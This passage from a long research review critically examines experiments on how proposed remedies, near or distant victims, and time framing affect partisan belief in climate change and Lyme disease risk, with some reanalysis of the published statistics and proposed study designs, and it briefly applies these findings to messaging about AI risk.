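Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), who explain the effect differently, ran the largest of these experiments and reported it in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset climate change, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air or spraying clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. The researchers expected this remedy to appeal to hierarchical individualists, who admire technology and industry and tend to doubt climate science. They recruited about 1,500 people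 in the United States and 1,500 in England, and measured their worldviews on the two cultural cognition scales.

Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, a group of scientists called for a stricter limit on carbon dioxide than the United Nations had approved. The pictures showed smokestacks and Indian women under a banner that read "SAVE THE CLIMATE". In another, the same scientists called for more investment in geoengineering, and the pictures showed machines for cleaning the air and whitening clouds. The control group read about a local board that wanted property developers to help pay for traffic lights.

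Everyone then read the same scientific article, which the researchers had compiled from real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had believed, and that the planned limits would not prevent coastal flooding or droughts like the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. Participants rated how sound the research was and, on a separate scale, how serious they thought climate change was.

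The working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, reports that hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 standard deviations more favorably after the geoengineering story than after the story about stricter limits. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to accept climate science readily, rated it 0.20 standard deviations less favorably, so the two groups moved closer together.

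Near the middle of a scale, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations moves about 7 people in 100 past a given point, far fewer than 33 in 100. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and different participants, but Kahan's estimate comes from far more people and is probably a better guide to the effect of changing a remedy.

The gap between the camps was about as wide after the geoengineering story as in the control group, and in the American sample the call for stricter limits widened it. That summarizes the results more accurately than Kahan and colleagues do in their abstract, where they claim that learning about geoengineering helps to offset polarization. They acknowledge that the reduction holds only relative to the story about limits, but reply that nobody outside a laboratory is in a control group, because people hear about climate change while others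 are arguing over what to do about it. This is a fair defense if a campaigner has to name a remedy, but the control group is the right comparison if she can leave the remedy out.

The remedies also affected people's worry less than their ratings of the research. The gap between the camps over the seriousness of climate change did not differ significantly between stories. On average, people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations. The experiment found no sign of the "moral hazard" some commentators had feared, in which hearing about a technical fix would make the public complacent.

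Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the news story misrepresented the science. The abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to cutting emissions, but in the story the scientists recommended it as a more effective alternative to even stricter limits. Readers who dislike limits may well have been attracted by the prospect of avoiding them. An honest campaigner would have to say that geoengineering could only help alongside cuts, and this experiment doesn't show how hierarchical individualists would respond to that message.

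A remedy that wins over one camp can also make the other camp less impressed by the evidence, as happened in Kahan's experiment. Campbell and Kay found no such effect in their temperature experiment, where the market remedy persuaded Republicans without putting off Democrats, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed an effect of that size. A campaigner who changes the remedy to please skeptics should therefore check how her existing supporters respond.

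### Unwelcome cure or sign of the other side

Campbell and Kahan both changed the remedy in their experiments, but they disagree about why it matters. Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership" and doesn't depend on being part of a group. On this view, a Republican who believes in free markets sees a carbon tax as a threat, and denying the warming removes the need for one.

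For Kahan and his coauthors, a remedy matters mainly because of what readers infer from it about the people who believe in the problem. The demand for stricter limits, with its smokestacks and banner, suggests that climate change is a cause for people who dislike business, and a hierarchical individualist who accepted the evidence would be siding with them. The remedy is thus a cue to whose cause this is. Such a cue could also work without any wish to protect a group, if it leads readers to trust the speaker less, as in the Bayesian example of Ana and Ben.

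If the remedy is a threat, having a Republican present it won't help, and the campaigner should offer a different one. If the remedy is a cue, a Republican messenger might be able to recommend regulation without losing Republican readers.

The experiments so far can't settle whether people react to a remedy itself or to the political side it signals, since the two go together in real life. The pictures in Kahan's news stories add to the problem because they signal a side without proposing any policy. Even the examples that Kafka and Campbell use to explain solution aversion have this difficulty. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About* recounts one in which childhood obesity was an uncontroversial problem until Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. Some conservatives may have disliked federal rules about lunch, but her involvement was also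 a very clear party cue.

*Solution spillover* found in its third experiment that the effect depends partly on zero-sum beliefs, meaning beliefs that one party can gain only at the other's expense. This hints that groups matter more than Campbell suggested in 2014. The finding makes more sense if people are asking which party would benefit from solving the problem, because someone who merely disliked regulation could doubt a problem that calls for it without holding zero-sum beliefs.

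In *Conservative Opposition to Climate Policy May be Partially Threat-Based*, Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues (2025) separate the threat of climate change from the threat of climate policy, and ask whether each is personal or collective, and economic or cultural. A coal miner may reject a carbon tax because he could lose his job, while a retired libertarian may reject it on principle. Solution aversion, as Campbell and Kay define it, refers to the libertarian's kind of objection.

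A better test would vary the remedy and the speaker's side separately. Suppose Republican readers see the same forecast with one of two remedies, from a speaker whom the text identifies as a Democrat or as a Republican. Once readers know the speaker's party, the remedy has much less to tell them about whose side the speaker is on. The two accounts then predict different levels of belief in the problem:

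| What Republican readers see | If the remedy is a threat | If the remedy is a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, proposed by a Democrat | Low | Low |
| Regulation, proposed by a Republican | Low | High |
| Market innovation, proposed by a Democrat | High | Low |
| Market innovation, proposed by a Republican | High | High |

Most existing experiments resemble the top and bottom rows, where the predictions agree. An experiment that tested the middle rows, where they differ, would be more informative. It would also need a group that reads the forecast without any remedy, to show whether adding a remedy lowers belief below its normal level.

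One complication is that readers might assume a Republican's regulation would be milder than a Democrat's, and so find it less threatening, or they might see the speaker as a traitor. Researchers can avoid this by having a neutral scientist give the forecast, then telling participants that a computer picked a remedy at random for them to read about. Participants then can't infer anything about the scientist from the remedy, although it could still remind them which party usually talks about the problem. Another option is to keep the speaker's recommendation but tell half of the readers that Congress has already ruled it out. Those readers can tell which side the speaker is on but have less reason to fear the policy, so if they still doubt the problem, that supports the cue explanation.

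Researchers have carried out parts of this design. The oil-drilling experiment on party labels showed that a label alone can change how good an argument seems. In other experiments, people were less persuaded by proposals on trade and taxation when the person making them disagreed with them about abortion or transgender rights. The economic proposal was the same, so people seem to have been responding to a cue. Agreement on those social issues didn't make the person correspondingly more persuasive, which is hard to explain if people were just working out whom to trust.

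*Controversy matters* included a group that read about no remedy, which the temperature experiment lacked. Participants read a newspaper column by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version the scientist only described the dangers. In another he also called for a law to warn the public about them, and in a third he called for a law that would regulate and mandate solutions. But the study was about how the remedy affects the scientist's credibility, which is only one step in the cue explanation. None of these experiments varied both the remedy and the speaker's side and then measured whether people believed in the problem.

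Any such test should also rule out protest answers. A Republican who has just read a case for a carbon tax may say he doesn't expect 3.2 degrees of warming, even if his expectation hasn't changed, because the questionnaire gives him no other way to object to the tax. Researchers can discourage this by paying people for accurate answers. A forecast for the end of the century can't be checked in time to do that, but the number of break-ins last year is on record, so Study 4 would be a good one to repeat with payments.

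### Frightening messages with and without a way out

The experiments on remedies so far treat the remedy as the unwelcome part of a message, whereas an older line of research treats it as comforting. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer argued that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by denying the warming. By this reasoning, a solution should reduce the threat. They reported that among people who strongly believed in a just world, a dire message reduced skepticism when it included a solution and increased it when it did not. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

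If this is right, a campaigner who makes a danger feel close and offers no way out could lose the people who most want the world to be fair. But the evidence is thin. The first of the two experiments had 97 undergraduates at Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. That leaves about 24 people in each group once they are divided by which of two messages they read and by whether they believed strongly or weakly in a just world. Feinberg and Willer later published a replication with two colleagues, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021). They introduced it by noting that psychologists still disagree about whether dire and solvable messages combine to raise or lower belief, and whether this depends on the reader's disposition.

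Research on system justification, the motive to see existing social arrangements as fair, good and inevitable, also gives reason for caution. People with this motive should resist environmental warnings less if the remedy seems to protect the existing system instead of overturning it. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports an attempt to replicate this effect, which sounds at least as plausible as solution aversion.

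Solution aversion and the just-world account imply different effects for some messages, such as a frightening message for Republicans that ends with a call for regulation. Adding that call should help under Feinberg and Willer's just-world account, because a remedy makes the danger seem solvable, but should hurt under Campbell and Kay's solution aversion account, because the audience dislikes the remedy. A remedy that the audience likes should help under both accounts, so they differ on whether an unpopular remedy is better than none.

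### Bringing the remedy closer along with the risk

Outrage Overload reports that Kafka and Campbell advise campaigners to offer several solutions, so that people can't reject the whole issue along with one of them. They also recommend working locally, because local problems often fall outside national political fights. The Climate Advocacy Lab similarly suggests that conservatives may respond best to free-market policies, conservative messengers, and messages that make climate change feel immediate and local.

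These pieces of advice may not fit together. A danger due in five years needs a remedy within five years, so a message that makes the danger seem closer usually makes the remedy seem closer too. Someone who can tolerate a carbon tax in 2050 may object strongly to one next spring. Construal level theory gives a reason to expect this, since people thinking about near events pay more attention to cost and inconvenience. Nearness could therefore increase solution aversion even among readers who find the danger more convincing.

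If Republicans respond less to "AI could harm your family within a few years" than to the same warning about future generations, they may be reacting to the danger or to the immediate government action they assume it would require. To separate these, an experimenter would need near and distant versions of the warning, each shown with no remedy, with regulation or with a market remedy, plus a no-message control. If Republicans responded less to the near version only when it came with regulation, the remedy would explain the difference. If they responded less to it whatever the remedy, nearness itself would be the likelier cause. The versions with no remedy are the hardest to interpret because readers may assume one, so the experimenter should also ask those readers what they think the speaker wants done.

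## Near and distant victims in climate stories

Hart and Nisbet (2011), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, found that Republicans became less supportive of climate policy after reading that climate change could make farmers ill in a place far from them. When the farmers lived nearby, Republicans' support hardly changed. Later researchers cite the result as a sign that climate messages can backfire, but the experiment did not find that making the risk feel near caused a backfire.

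### West Nile virus in New York, Georgia and France

Hart and Nisbet recruited 240 adults in shopping malls in rural upstate New York and gave each a $5 gift card. A third of them served as a control group and read no story. The rest read a made-up news story, based on Associated Press reporting, about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. It named and pictured eight farmers who might be at risk. Half of the readers learned that the farmers lived in upstate New York, and the other half that they lived in Georgia or France. The headline, text and farmers' names differed between versions, but the photographs were the same.

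Hart and Nisbet expected Republicans to look for reasons not to identify with the victims, and thought distance would give them one. They predicted that Republicans who read about distant farmers would support climate policy less than Republicans who read nothing, and the results fit. The distant story's effect on support, compared with reading nothing, was more negative the more Republican the reader was (β = −.34, which is b3 from the earlier formula expressed in standard deviations), and among Republicans the story lowered support. Both stories raised support among Democrats. Hart and Nisbet describe the Republicans who read the local story as "unmoved".

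They advise communicators to focus on local effects and, when writing about distant places, to mention what the problem means locally. In *Climate Change in My Back Yard* (2011), the environmental think tank Sightline drew the same lesson from the study. However, the study's abstract mentions a boomerang effect among Republicans without specifying which story caused it, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that local stories are the ones that backfire.

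### How large the backfire was

The published coefficients are in standard deviations, but the paper gives enough detail to convert them roughly into points on the support scale, which runs from 3 to 21. With P on the same party scale as in the earlier formula, the effect of the distant story is about 2.3 − 0.9P and that of the local story is about 1.8 − 0.5P. The next table gives these effects at the three positions where Hart and Nisbet compared the groups.

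| Position on the party scale | Effect of the local story | Effect of the distant story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, close to "Democrat" | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| 2.6, the sample average | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4.5, between "leans Republican" and "Republican" | −0.4 | −1.7 |

The distant story resembles the first invented case in the opening section. Hart and Nisbet call people at 4.5 "strongly partisan Republicans", although many only leaned toward the party.

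The result for the local story is harder to interpret. Its coefficient was −.19, which is only marginally significant according to the paper's text but significant at the usual 5% level according to a star in the results table. If the table is right, the local story polarized readers too. The converted figures suggest that the text is right, because the slope is about 1.7 times its standard error, and a significant result usually needs a ratio of about two.

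A simple calculation shows how little a study of this size can reveal about Republicans. Each of the three groups had about 80 people. Suppose a third of them, or 27, were Republicans. Support had a standard deviation of 4.3, so the standard error of a difference between two groups of Republicans is

4.3 × √(1/27 + 1/27) ≈ 1.2 points.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here that is about 3.3 points, almost a fifth of the whole scale, so the study would not reliably detect smaller effects.

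Hart and Nisbet's own regression is more precise than this because it uses everyone on the seven-point party scale, not only the Republicans, and accounts for other influences such as whether a person believes that humans cause climate change. The standard error for a reader at 4.5 is probably about 0.8, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The 1.7-point drop after the distant story then only just differs from zero. The local story's effect could be anywhere from a drop of 2 points to a gain of 1.2, so "unmoved" fairly describes the best estimate, but the data can't rule out a local backfire as large as the distant one. The 1.3-point difference between the two stories among these Republicans is also within the margin of error.

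The no-message control group adds to the uncertainty. After the regression accounted for beliefs about the cause of climate change, party made almost no difference to support in that group (β = −.06), with less than a point between a strong Democrat and a strong Republican. This is surprising, because Hart and Nisbet begin their paper by describing how far apart the parties already were. Perhaps Democrats and Republicans in this town agreed on policy until a story reminded them of their differences. Or the 80 people who read nothing may, by chance, have included some unusually supportive Republicans or unusually unsupportive Democrats. Since the researchers compared both stories with the same 80 people, a control group like that would make both stories look more polarizing than they were.

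### Regulation and taxes in the outcome

The policy questions create a different problem. Hart and Nisbet had participants rate three statements from 1 to 7 and added up the ratings. One statement called for an immediate increase in regulation of industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas, and another for an immediate increase in taxes on them. Many Republicans dislike both remedies. The third statement, which they scored in reverse, was that concern about climate change is unwarranted and no action is needed, which combines a judgment of the threat with a judgment about action.

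Dislike of taxes can't explain the backfire by itself, because the Republicans who read nothing answered the same questions. The story would have to make that dislike matter more, perhaps by making a new tax seem more likely. A Republican might finish the story more worried about West Nile virus than before, but realize that someone will use it to argue for more government and lower her ratings of regulation and taxes from 5 to 4 each. If her answer to the third question moved one point toward concern, her total would still fall by a point, and she would be counted as less supportive even though she was more worried.

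That would be a backfire for a campaigner who wants a carbon tax, but not for one who wants people to take the disease seriously. It would also be close to the reverse of solution aversion, with concern about the problem strengthening opposition to the remedy. Separate results for the three items would help tell these possibilities apart, but the paper reports only the total.

### Who felt close to the farmers

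Hart and Nisbet explain their results by how far readers identified with the farmers, which they measured with statements such as "The people in the story have problems like my own". Among readers of the local story, identification rose by 1.9 points with each step toward the Republican end of the party scale. Among readers of the distant story, it rose by only 0.2 points. These coefficients suggest that Republicans felt much closer than Democrats to the local farmers, but that both felt about equally close to the distant ones. This differs slightly from Hart and Nisbet's conclusion that the distant story divided Democrats and Republicans in how much they identified with the victims.

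This result favors proximity messages, because the story about local farmers had an advantage with the readers who were hardest to persuade. The reason may be that Republicans in a rural area are more likely to know farmers or be farmers. But the effect on policy support was small. Strong Republicans identified with the distant farmers about 5.5 points less than with the local ones, on a scale from 4 to 28, and this translated into about 0.6 points less support. That figure assumes that identifying with the farmers caused the support, which the experiment didn't test, because the researchers controlled only which story people read.

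A lack of identification also explains a weak response better than a negative one. A reader who feels nothing for a French farmer has no new reason to support or oppose a tax. Hart and Nisbet suggest that distant victims can make people think of the problem as someone else's, which could lower their support. Distance might also matter less than what readers think of the place. Some Republicans may have disliked France for unrelated reasons, and the researchers used two distant places partly to guard against this. But the distant group had only about 27 Republicans, so about 13 would have read about each place, far too few to show whether Georgia and France had the same effect.

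### Closer examples and the ideological gap

Two later, larger experiments also found that readers are more divided when climate change seems distant. Chu and Yang (2018), in *Taking climate change here and now*, surveyed 1,086 American adults. Some saw a nearby, familiar example of the effects of climate change, and others saw a distant, unfamiliar one. Liberals and conservatives differed less in how they perceived climate change when the example was nearby.

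Nearness did not have the same effect on views about policy. People's worldviews and environmental values predicted their support for climate policies and their willingness to act, whichever example they saw. A conservative who accepts that a threat is real can still object to the usual remedy, so it may be easier to narrow differences in perception than in policy preferences. The narrower gap doesn't show that the close example made conservatives more concerned, since the gap would also narrow if liberals cared less about a nearby problem than about a distant one.

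In Chu and Yang's *Their Economy and Our Health* (2020), 854 Americans watched an animated video, set in the United States or Indonesia, about how climate change affects either coffee or babesiosis, a disease spread by ticks. Liberals and conservatives were further apart in how they saw the risk and in their support for policy when the video was set in Indonesia. They were also further apart over the disease than over coffee. Hart and Nisbet's story was also about a disease, so the topic may have made its readers more partisan wherever the farmers lived. The 2020 experiment can show polarization but not backfire, because everyone in it watched a video.

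Neither experiment isolated the effect of place. In the first, the nearby example was also the familiar one, and in the second, the people in the nearby place were fellow Americans. Chu and Yang offer two explanations for the wider gap at a distance. One is construal level theory, which predicts that people rely more on their ideology when they think about something far away. The other is that people identify less with distant victims, which leaves those who already doubted climate change with little reason to support action. If construal level theory is right, nearness in place or time should help whoever the victims are, but if identification matters more, readers need to care about the victims, and where those victims live shouldn't matter much.

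### Separating place, time and people

Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025) point out in *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* that earlier studies, including Hart and Nisbet's, usually changed the place and the victims together. Their own experiment can separate the effects of the two. In early 2025 they told 700 Republicans that the U.S. Geological Survey links greenhouse gases to flooding, then asked them to imagine a series of floods. Each flood had five features, which the researchers chose randomly and independently of one another.

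| Feature | Near or severe version | Distant or mild version | Effect of the near or severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The reader's own county | A county in a faraway state | Little, except on support for flood defenses |
| Time | One year from now | Ten years from now | Mostly none |
| Likelihood | Extremely likely | Slightly likely | Mostly none |
| People | Areas with many Republican voters | Areas with many Democratic voters | 2 to 5 points more support for climate action |
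| Severity | About 100 dead and 100 injured | A handful injured, none dead | 3 to 10 points more |

This design is called a conjoint experiment. Five features with two versions each make 32 possible floods. Each participant rated five of them, giving 3,500 sets of answers. To find the effect of place, the researchers compared the average answer for floods in the participant's own county with the average for floods far away. The other features varied at random within both sets, so they balance out.

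When a flood would hit areas with many Republican voters, Republicans were more supportive of government spending to cut emissions and prevent floods, and more willing to discuss climate policy online. The difference was larger among those who identified strongly with the party. Republicans' willingness to raise the subject face to face didn't reliably change, and their ranking of climate change against issues such as the economy moved only slightly.

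The figure of 2 to 5 points is a percentage of the answer scale, which a campaigner could easily mistake for a percentage of people. On a seven-point scale, it amounts to between 0.1 and 0.3 of a step. The backfire in Hart and Nisbet's study was about 9 points by the same measure, but that is probably an overestimate because the study had so few Republicans.

The victims also belonged either to the reader's own party or to the opposing party, with no neutral version for comparison. Republican readers may have felt more sympathy than usual for Republican victims, or less than usual for Democratic victims. In the second case, a campaigner would gain nothing by adding that Republicans live in the flood zone, because readers would already feel the normal amount of sympathy if the message didn't mention party.

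The test of place may have been slightly unfair. Because the features varied independently, half of the floods in a reader's own county threatened areas with many Democratic voters. A Republican living in a Republican part of the county could reasonably infer that the flood would not reach their own house. The one clear benefit of describing a nearby flood was greater support for flood defenses, as would be expected from self-interested readers who think some of the money will be spent locally.

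Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearness itself provokes Republicans. Messages about floods closer in place or time didn't make them noticeably less supportive than messages about distant floods, even though the sample was large enough to detect quite small differences. However, Wang and colleagues didn't include a control group that received no message or any Democrats for comparison, and their paper is still a draft.

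Other experiments that varied only geographic distance found equally little effect. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018), in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, used a visual task that made the Maldives look fairly close to the United States or very far away. People who saw the closer version judged the islands to be closer and described the effects of climate change there in more concrete terms, but they were no more supportive of climate policy. Because the islands, their people and the danger were the same in both versions, this is an unusually clean test of geographic distance.

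Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2025), in *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather Events*, gave 972 people in Britain an article about a flood in Germany, the same article set in Madagascar, or a general article on climate change and flooding. Readers used more emotional language about the German flood, but their sense of the risk, support for policy and behavior were the same in all three groups. Germany is nearer and more familiar to British readers than Madagascar, but nearness and familiarity together did not change their opinions about climate change.

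If AI resembles floods in this respect, any benefit of the sentence "AI could harm your family within a few years" should come mostly from "your family" rather than "within a few years". Families aren't partisan groups, so the closeness of the victims is a reason to expect a stronger response from both Democrats and Republicans.

### Messages about the reader's own state or city

Local messages did better when researchers asked about local problems. Wiest, Raymond and Clawson (2015), in *Framing, partisan predispositions, and public opinion on climate change*, showed people in Indiana one of four videos. The experiment had 198 participants at a university, according to the Center for Public Interest Communications' *For Action on the Climate, Keep Your Messages Local* (2015). Two videos described effects in Indiana, such as new farm pests, and two described similar effects elsewhere, such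 as new pests in Europe and Asia. One video in each pair also mentioned possible benefits, such as a longer growing season.

People who saw a local video were more than twice as likely to call climate change a "very serious" problem for Indiana. They were also more supportive of action by state and local government, whatever their party. Republicans and independents, but not Democrats, became more willing to act on climate change themselves. This is the opposite of a partisan backfire, because the local videos had the most effect on the people who would be expected to resist them if identity-protective cognition were at work.

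Nearness in place produced the effect, but the wording of the questions contributed to it. People who have just watched a video about pests in Indiana have learned something about how serious the problem is there, so they should give higher answers than people who watched a video about pests in Europe, even if nearness has no psychological effect. This can't explain why only Republicans and independents became more willing to act, but with about 50 people per video, each party's result rests on a small group.

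The proposed remedy was also local, and a Republican who dislikes federal regulation may have fewer objections to a plan from the statehouse in Indianapolis. Wiest and colleagues may therefore have avoided some of the resistance that Hart and Nisbet met when they asked about immediate taxes and regulation. However, any mention of benefits from climate change made people in all parties see the problem as less serious, and made Democrats less supportive of local policy.

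Wiest and colleagues compared local videos with global ones, but not with the absence of a climate message. Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in a larger experiment, reported in *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change*. They recruited 1,200 people in Chicago and Miami. Half watched a well-known weathercaster from their own city explain in three short videos how climate change was affecting the local weather. The other half watched the same person give three ordinary forecasts.

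The climate videos raised concern from 8.12 to 8.57 on an 11-point scale, and the expectation of harm to people in the viewer's community from 7.33 to 7.78. In the main analysis, liberals and conservatives responded about equally. The researchers also asked half of the participants for their views before the videos, to see how much each person changed. In this group, conservatives changed more than liberals in how personally relevant they found climate change, but less in how much harm they expected in their community. In an additional analysis, the effect depended on people's prior beliefs in combination with their ideology, so the response may have been somewhat less uniform than the main result suggests.

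This is better evidence than Hart and Nisbet's about whether local messages backfire, because the sample was five times as large and the researchers balanced it by ideology. It is weaker evidence about why the videos worked. No participants watched a weathercaster discuss climate change in a distant city, so the gains could be due to the local content, to a familiar and trusted presenter, or simply to hearing about climate change. Three of the seven authors worked for Climate Central, which helps run the program behind the videos, so an independent replication would be useful.

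A campaign outside the laboratory had a similar result. *Bringing the Heat Home* describes television spots about local damage to nature and business, shown on only one cable provider in a historically conservative part of the United States. Denial of global warming fell, according to the study. The spots presented the damage as close in time, close in place and affecting people like the viewers, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. Viewers had also chosen their own cable provider, and the customers of different providers may differ in other ways.

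One experiment suggests that a local message can backfire with some people, though it compared them by values rather than party. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) describes how Schoenefeld and McCauley told Vermont residents about a flood in either Vermont or Pakistan. People who cared more about their own success and power were less willing to act after reading about Vermont than after reading about Pakistan or no flood. People who cared more about others and nature were willing to act whichever version they read. The sample was very liberal, so the 2025 study tested local and distant messages in Texas, where politics are more varied.

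The Texas messages had no overall effect on how people saw the risk, what policies they supported or what they intended to do. They also didn't change how close climate change felt, possibly because Texans had already been through enough storms and heat to think of it as close. The researchers excluded 305 of the 777 people who finished the survey for failing attention checks, one of which asked people to summarize the message. Dropping people for how they responded to a message can make the groups less comparable. It also removes readers who skim, whom campaigners may most need to reach.

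*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) covers the largest test, in which 51,224 people in 60 countries received one of eleven messages or exercises or, as a control, read a passage of literature. One of the eleven described recent natural disasters in the participants' own country and asked them to write a few lines about how climate change was affecting their community. Three of the eleven raised both belief in climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum, but this was not one of them.

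One of those three asked people to write a letter to a child they were close to, who would read it 25 years later as an adult. The exercise set the danger far in the future but linked it to someone the writer loved. It also asked people to describe what they were doing to keep the planet habitable, so it may have worked partly because they had to account for their own actions.

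## Lyme disease now or in ten years, and other tests of backfire

An experiment on Lyme disease, an infection caught from tick bites, is the strongest evidence so far that nearness in time can make a message backfire along party lines. In *How motivated reasoning and temporal frames may polarize opinions about wildlife disease*, Roh, McComas and colleagues (2015) had people read that human activity was helping to spread the disease. Republicans who read that it was a major problem "today" were less willing to help conserve nature than Republicans who read nothing. When the same text said "in the next 10 years", Republicans answered much like those who had read nothing.

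### Why people might resist a near risk more

Roh and colleagues predicted this because a risk that exists today seems more relevant to readers than one that lies years ahead, and people think harder about what seems relevant to them. The researchers drew on dual-process models, which distinguish careful reading, where people weigh the merits of an argument, from quicker reading, where they rely on first impressions. Careful readers have more opportunity than skimmers to object to claims that offend their values.

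On this argument, a message that makes a risk feel near backfires only when it also contains something the reader wants to reject. The researchers expected Republicans to want to reject the claim that people had caused an environmental problem, and Democrats to want to reject a message that blamed only wildlife. By the same reasoning, a warning that AI could soon harm the reader's family should not backfire with Republicans unless it also attacks something they value, such as private business.

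The last step, from careful reading to resistance, is the weakest. In the tuition experiments that Kunda reviewed, people with a personal stake were persuaded less by weak arguments but more by strong ones. Careful reading should therefore make a message less persuasive only if its arguments are poor or the reader is already looking for faults.

Even a reader who finds many faults in a message has no obvious reason to end up less convinced than if she had never seen it. Guess and Coppock describe one way this could happen. A challenging message may remind well-informed people of counterarguments they would not otherwise have thought of, and these could outweigh the message.

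### What the Lyme disease experiment found

The researchers recruited 460 adults from a nationally representative panel in November 2012 and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group of 101 went straight to the questions. The other four groups, of 85 to 98 people each, read different versions of a page about the symptoms, treatment and causes of Lyme disease. Two versions gave suburban development as the cause, which had brought people closer to ticks and driven out the predators that eat mice. The other two gave only growing numbers of mice and deer as the cause. In each pair, one version described the problem as happening now and the other as happening in the next ten years.

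Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how relevant removing wildlife habitat was as a cause of wildlife disease. They also said how likely they were to do eight things for parks and natural areas in the next three months, such as picking up litter, giving money or signing a petition. The researchers averaged these eight answers into a score from 1 to 6.

The next table shows how far each page moved people compared with the no-message control group, after adjusting for age, sex, race, income and education. In the formula from the opening section, P is now 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, so the Democratic figures are b1 and the Republican figures are b1 + b3.

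| Page | Conservation, Democrats | Conservation, Republicans | Habitat, Democrats | Habitat, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans to blame, today | +0.27 | −0.63 | +1.27 | −0.68 |
| Humans to blame, next ten years | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.86 | +0.07 |
| Wildlife to blame, today | +0.01 | −0.23 | +0.39 | −0.60 |
| Wildlife to blame, next ten years | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.39 | −0.28 |

For the page that blamed humans and placed the problem today, b3 was statistically significant for both conservation (−0.90) and habitat (−1.95). Both Republican declines were also significant, but only barely (p = .04 each). The parties did not differ significantly in how they responded to the other three pages.

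The "boomerang" meets the definition of backfire because the researchers measured it against people who had read nothing. But neither question measured how worried people were about Lyme disease. As in Hart and Nisbet's study, a Republican could have become more worried and still counted toward the backfire.

### How much of the effect came from nearness

Roh and colleagues compared each page with the control group but did not report a direct test of the near page against the distant one. The published figures allow a rough one. Among Republicans, conservation scores were 0.58 points lower with the near page that blamed humans than with the distant page. The margin of error is about 0.6, so the difference falls just short of significance. On the habitat question, the difference was 0.75, with a margin of about 0.7.

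When the page gave only wildlife as the cause, the near and distant versions differed by 0.04 points on conservation and 0.32 on habitat, both well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that nearness alone put Republicans off. That fits the researchers' argument, but the study was too small to show that nearness matters more when humans are the cause. The best estimate of that extra effect on conservation is 0.54 points (0.58 − 0.04), give or take about 0.8.

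The control group's ratings are also odd. Republicans who read nothing rated habitat loss as more relevant to disease than Democrats who read nothing did (5.49 against 4.61), although the researchers had assumed Republicans would be more reluctant to blame people. After reading the near page that blamed humans, Republicans averaged 4.81, still higher than Democrats who had read nothing. Roh and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have been thinking of beneficial human influence, such as advances in medicine, but that doesn't fit a question about removing habitat.

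A simpler explanation is chance, since the control group contained fewer than 50 Republicans. If they happened to give unusually high answers, every page would look worse among Republicans than it was. That would explain why seven of the eight Republican figures in the table are negative, including all four for the pages that blamed only mice and deer, which should have suited Republicans. Comparing the near and distant pages avoids this problem because it doesn't use the control group, but without a control group it can't show a backfire.

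The prediction for Democrats failed. If careful reading makes partisans resist unwelcome claims, Democrats who read that wildlife was to blame today should have insisted more on human causes and conservation, but they didn't to any significant degree. Roh and colleagues suggest that Democrats' views on conservation were already too settled for one page to change. That is possible, but the argument's prediction still held for only one of the two parties.

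The experiment also didn't measure how carefully participants read. The researchers checked that people blamed humans more after reading the pages that presented humans as responsible, but they acknowledge that they can't know whether the timing changed how deeply people thought. The near and distant pages differed by only a few words, and 92% of participants had already heard of Lyme disease. Many of them presumably knew it was a current problem, whichever page they read.

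They do offer some evidence for another part of the process, that Republicans became less willing to conserve nature because they had rejected the claim about habitat. After controlling for people's answers on habitat, the party difference in the page's effect on conservation shrank from −0.90 to −0.63 and was no longer significant. But 70% of the difference remained, so the habitat answers explain a minority of it at best.

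Politics may explain the result better than attention does. In three experiments reported in *What Motivates Reasoning?*, labeling information "political" made people want to argue against it, and their opinions polarized. They showed no such motive without the label. A page about suburban development destroying habitat may sound more political than a page about mice. Roh and colleagues also began collecting data two days after the 2012 presidential election, when many people may have been unusually quick to take sides.

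Solution aversion is another possible explanation. If development is causing disease today, the obvious remedy is to restrict building soon, whereas a problem expected over the next ten years leaves more time for a less drastic remedy.

Researchers could test the attention argument properly by giving Republicans near and distant versions of a message, with either strong or weak arguments, and asking them to list their thoughts as they read. If nearness makes people read more carefully, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments should be larger in the near version. If nearness makes them defensive, they should resist even the strong arguments and list more objections to them.

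### A disease of deer

*Public understanding of One Health messages* (Roh, Rickard and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment by the same team on chronic wasting disease, a fatal illness of deer and elk. (One Health treats the health of people, animals and their environments as connected.) The team ran the experiment with 355 adults in November and December 2012, and divided them by how much they cared about plants and animals instead of by party. The pages again blamed either human activity or animals, and described the disease as a problem today or in the next ten years.

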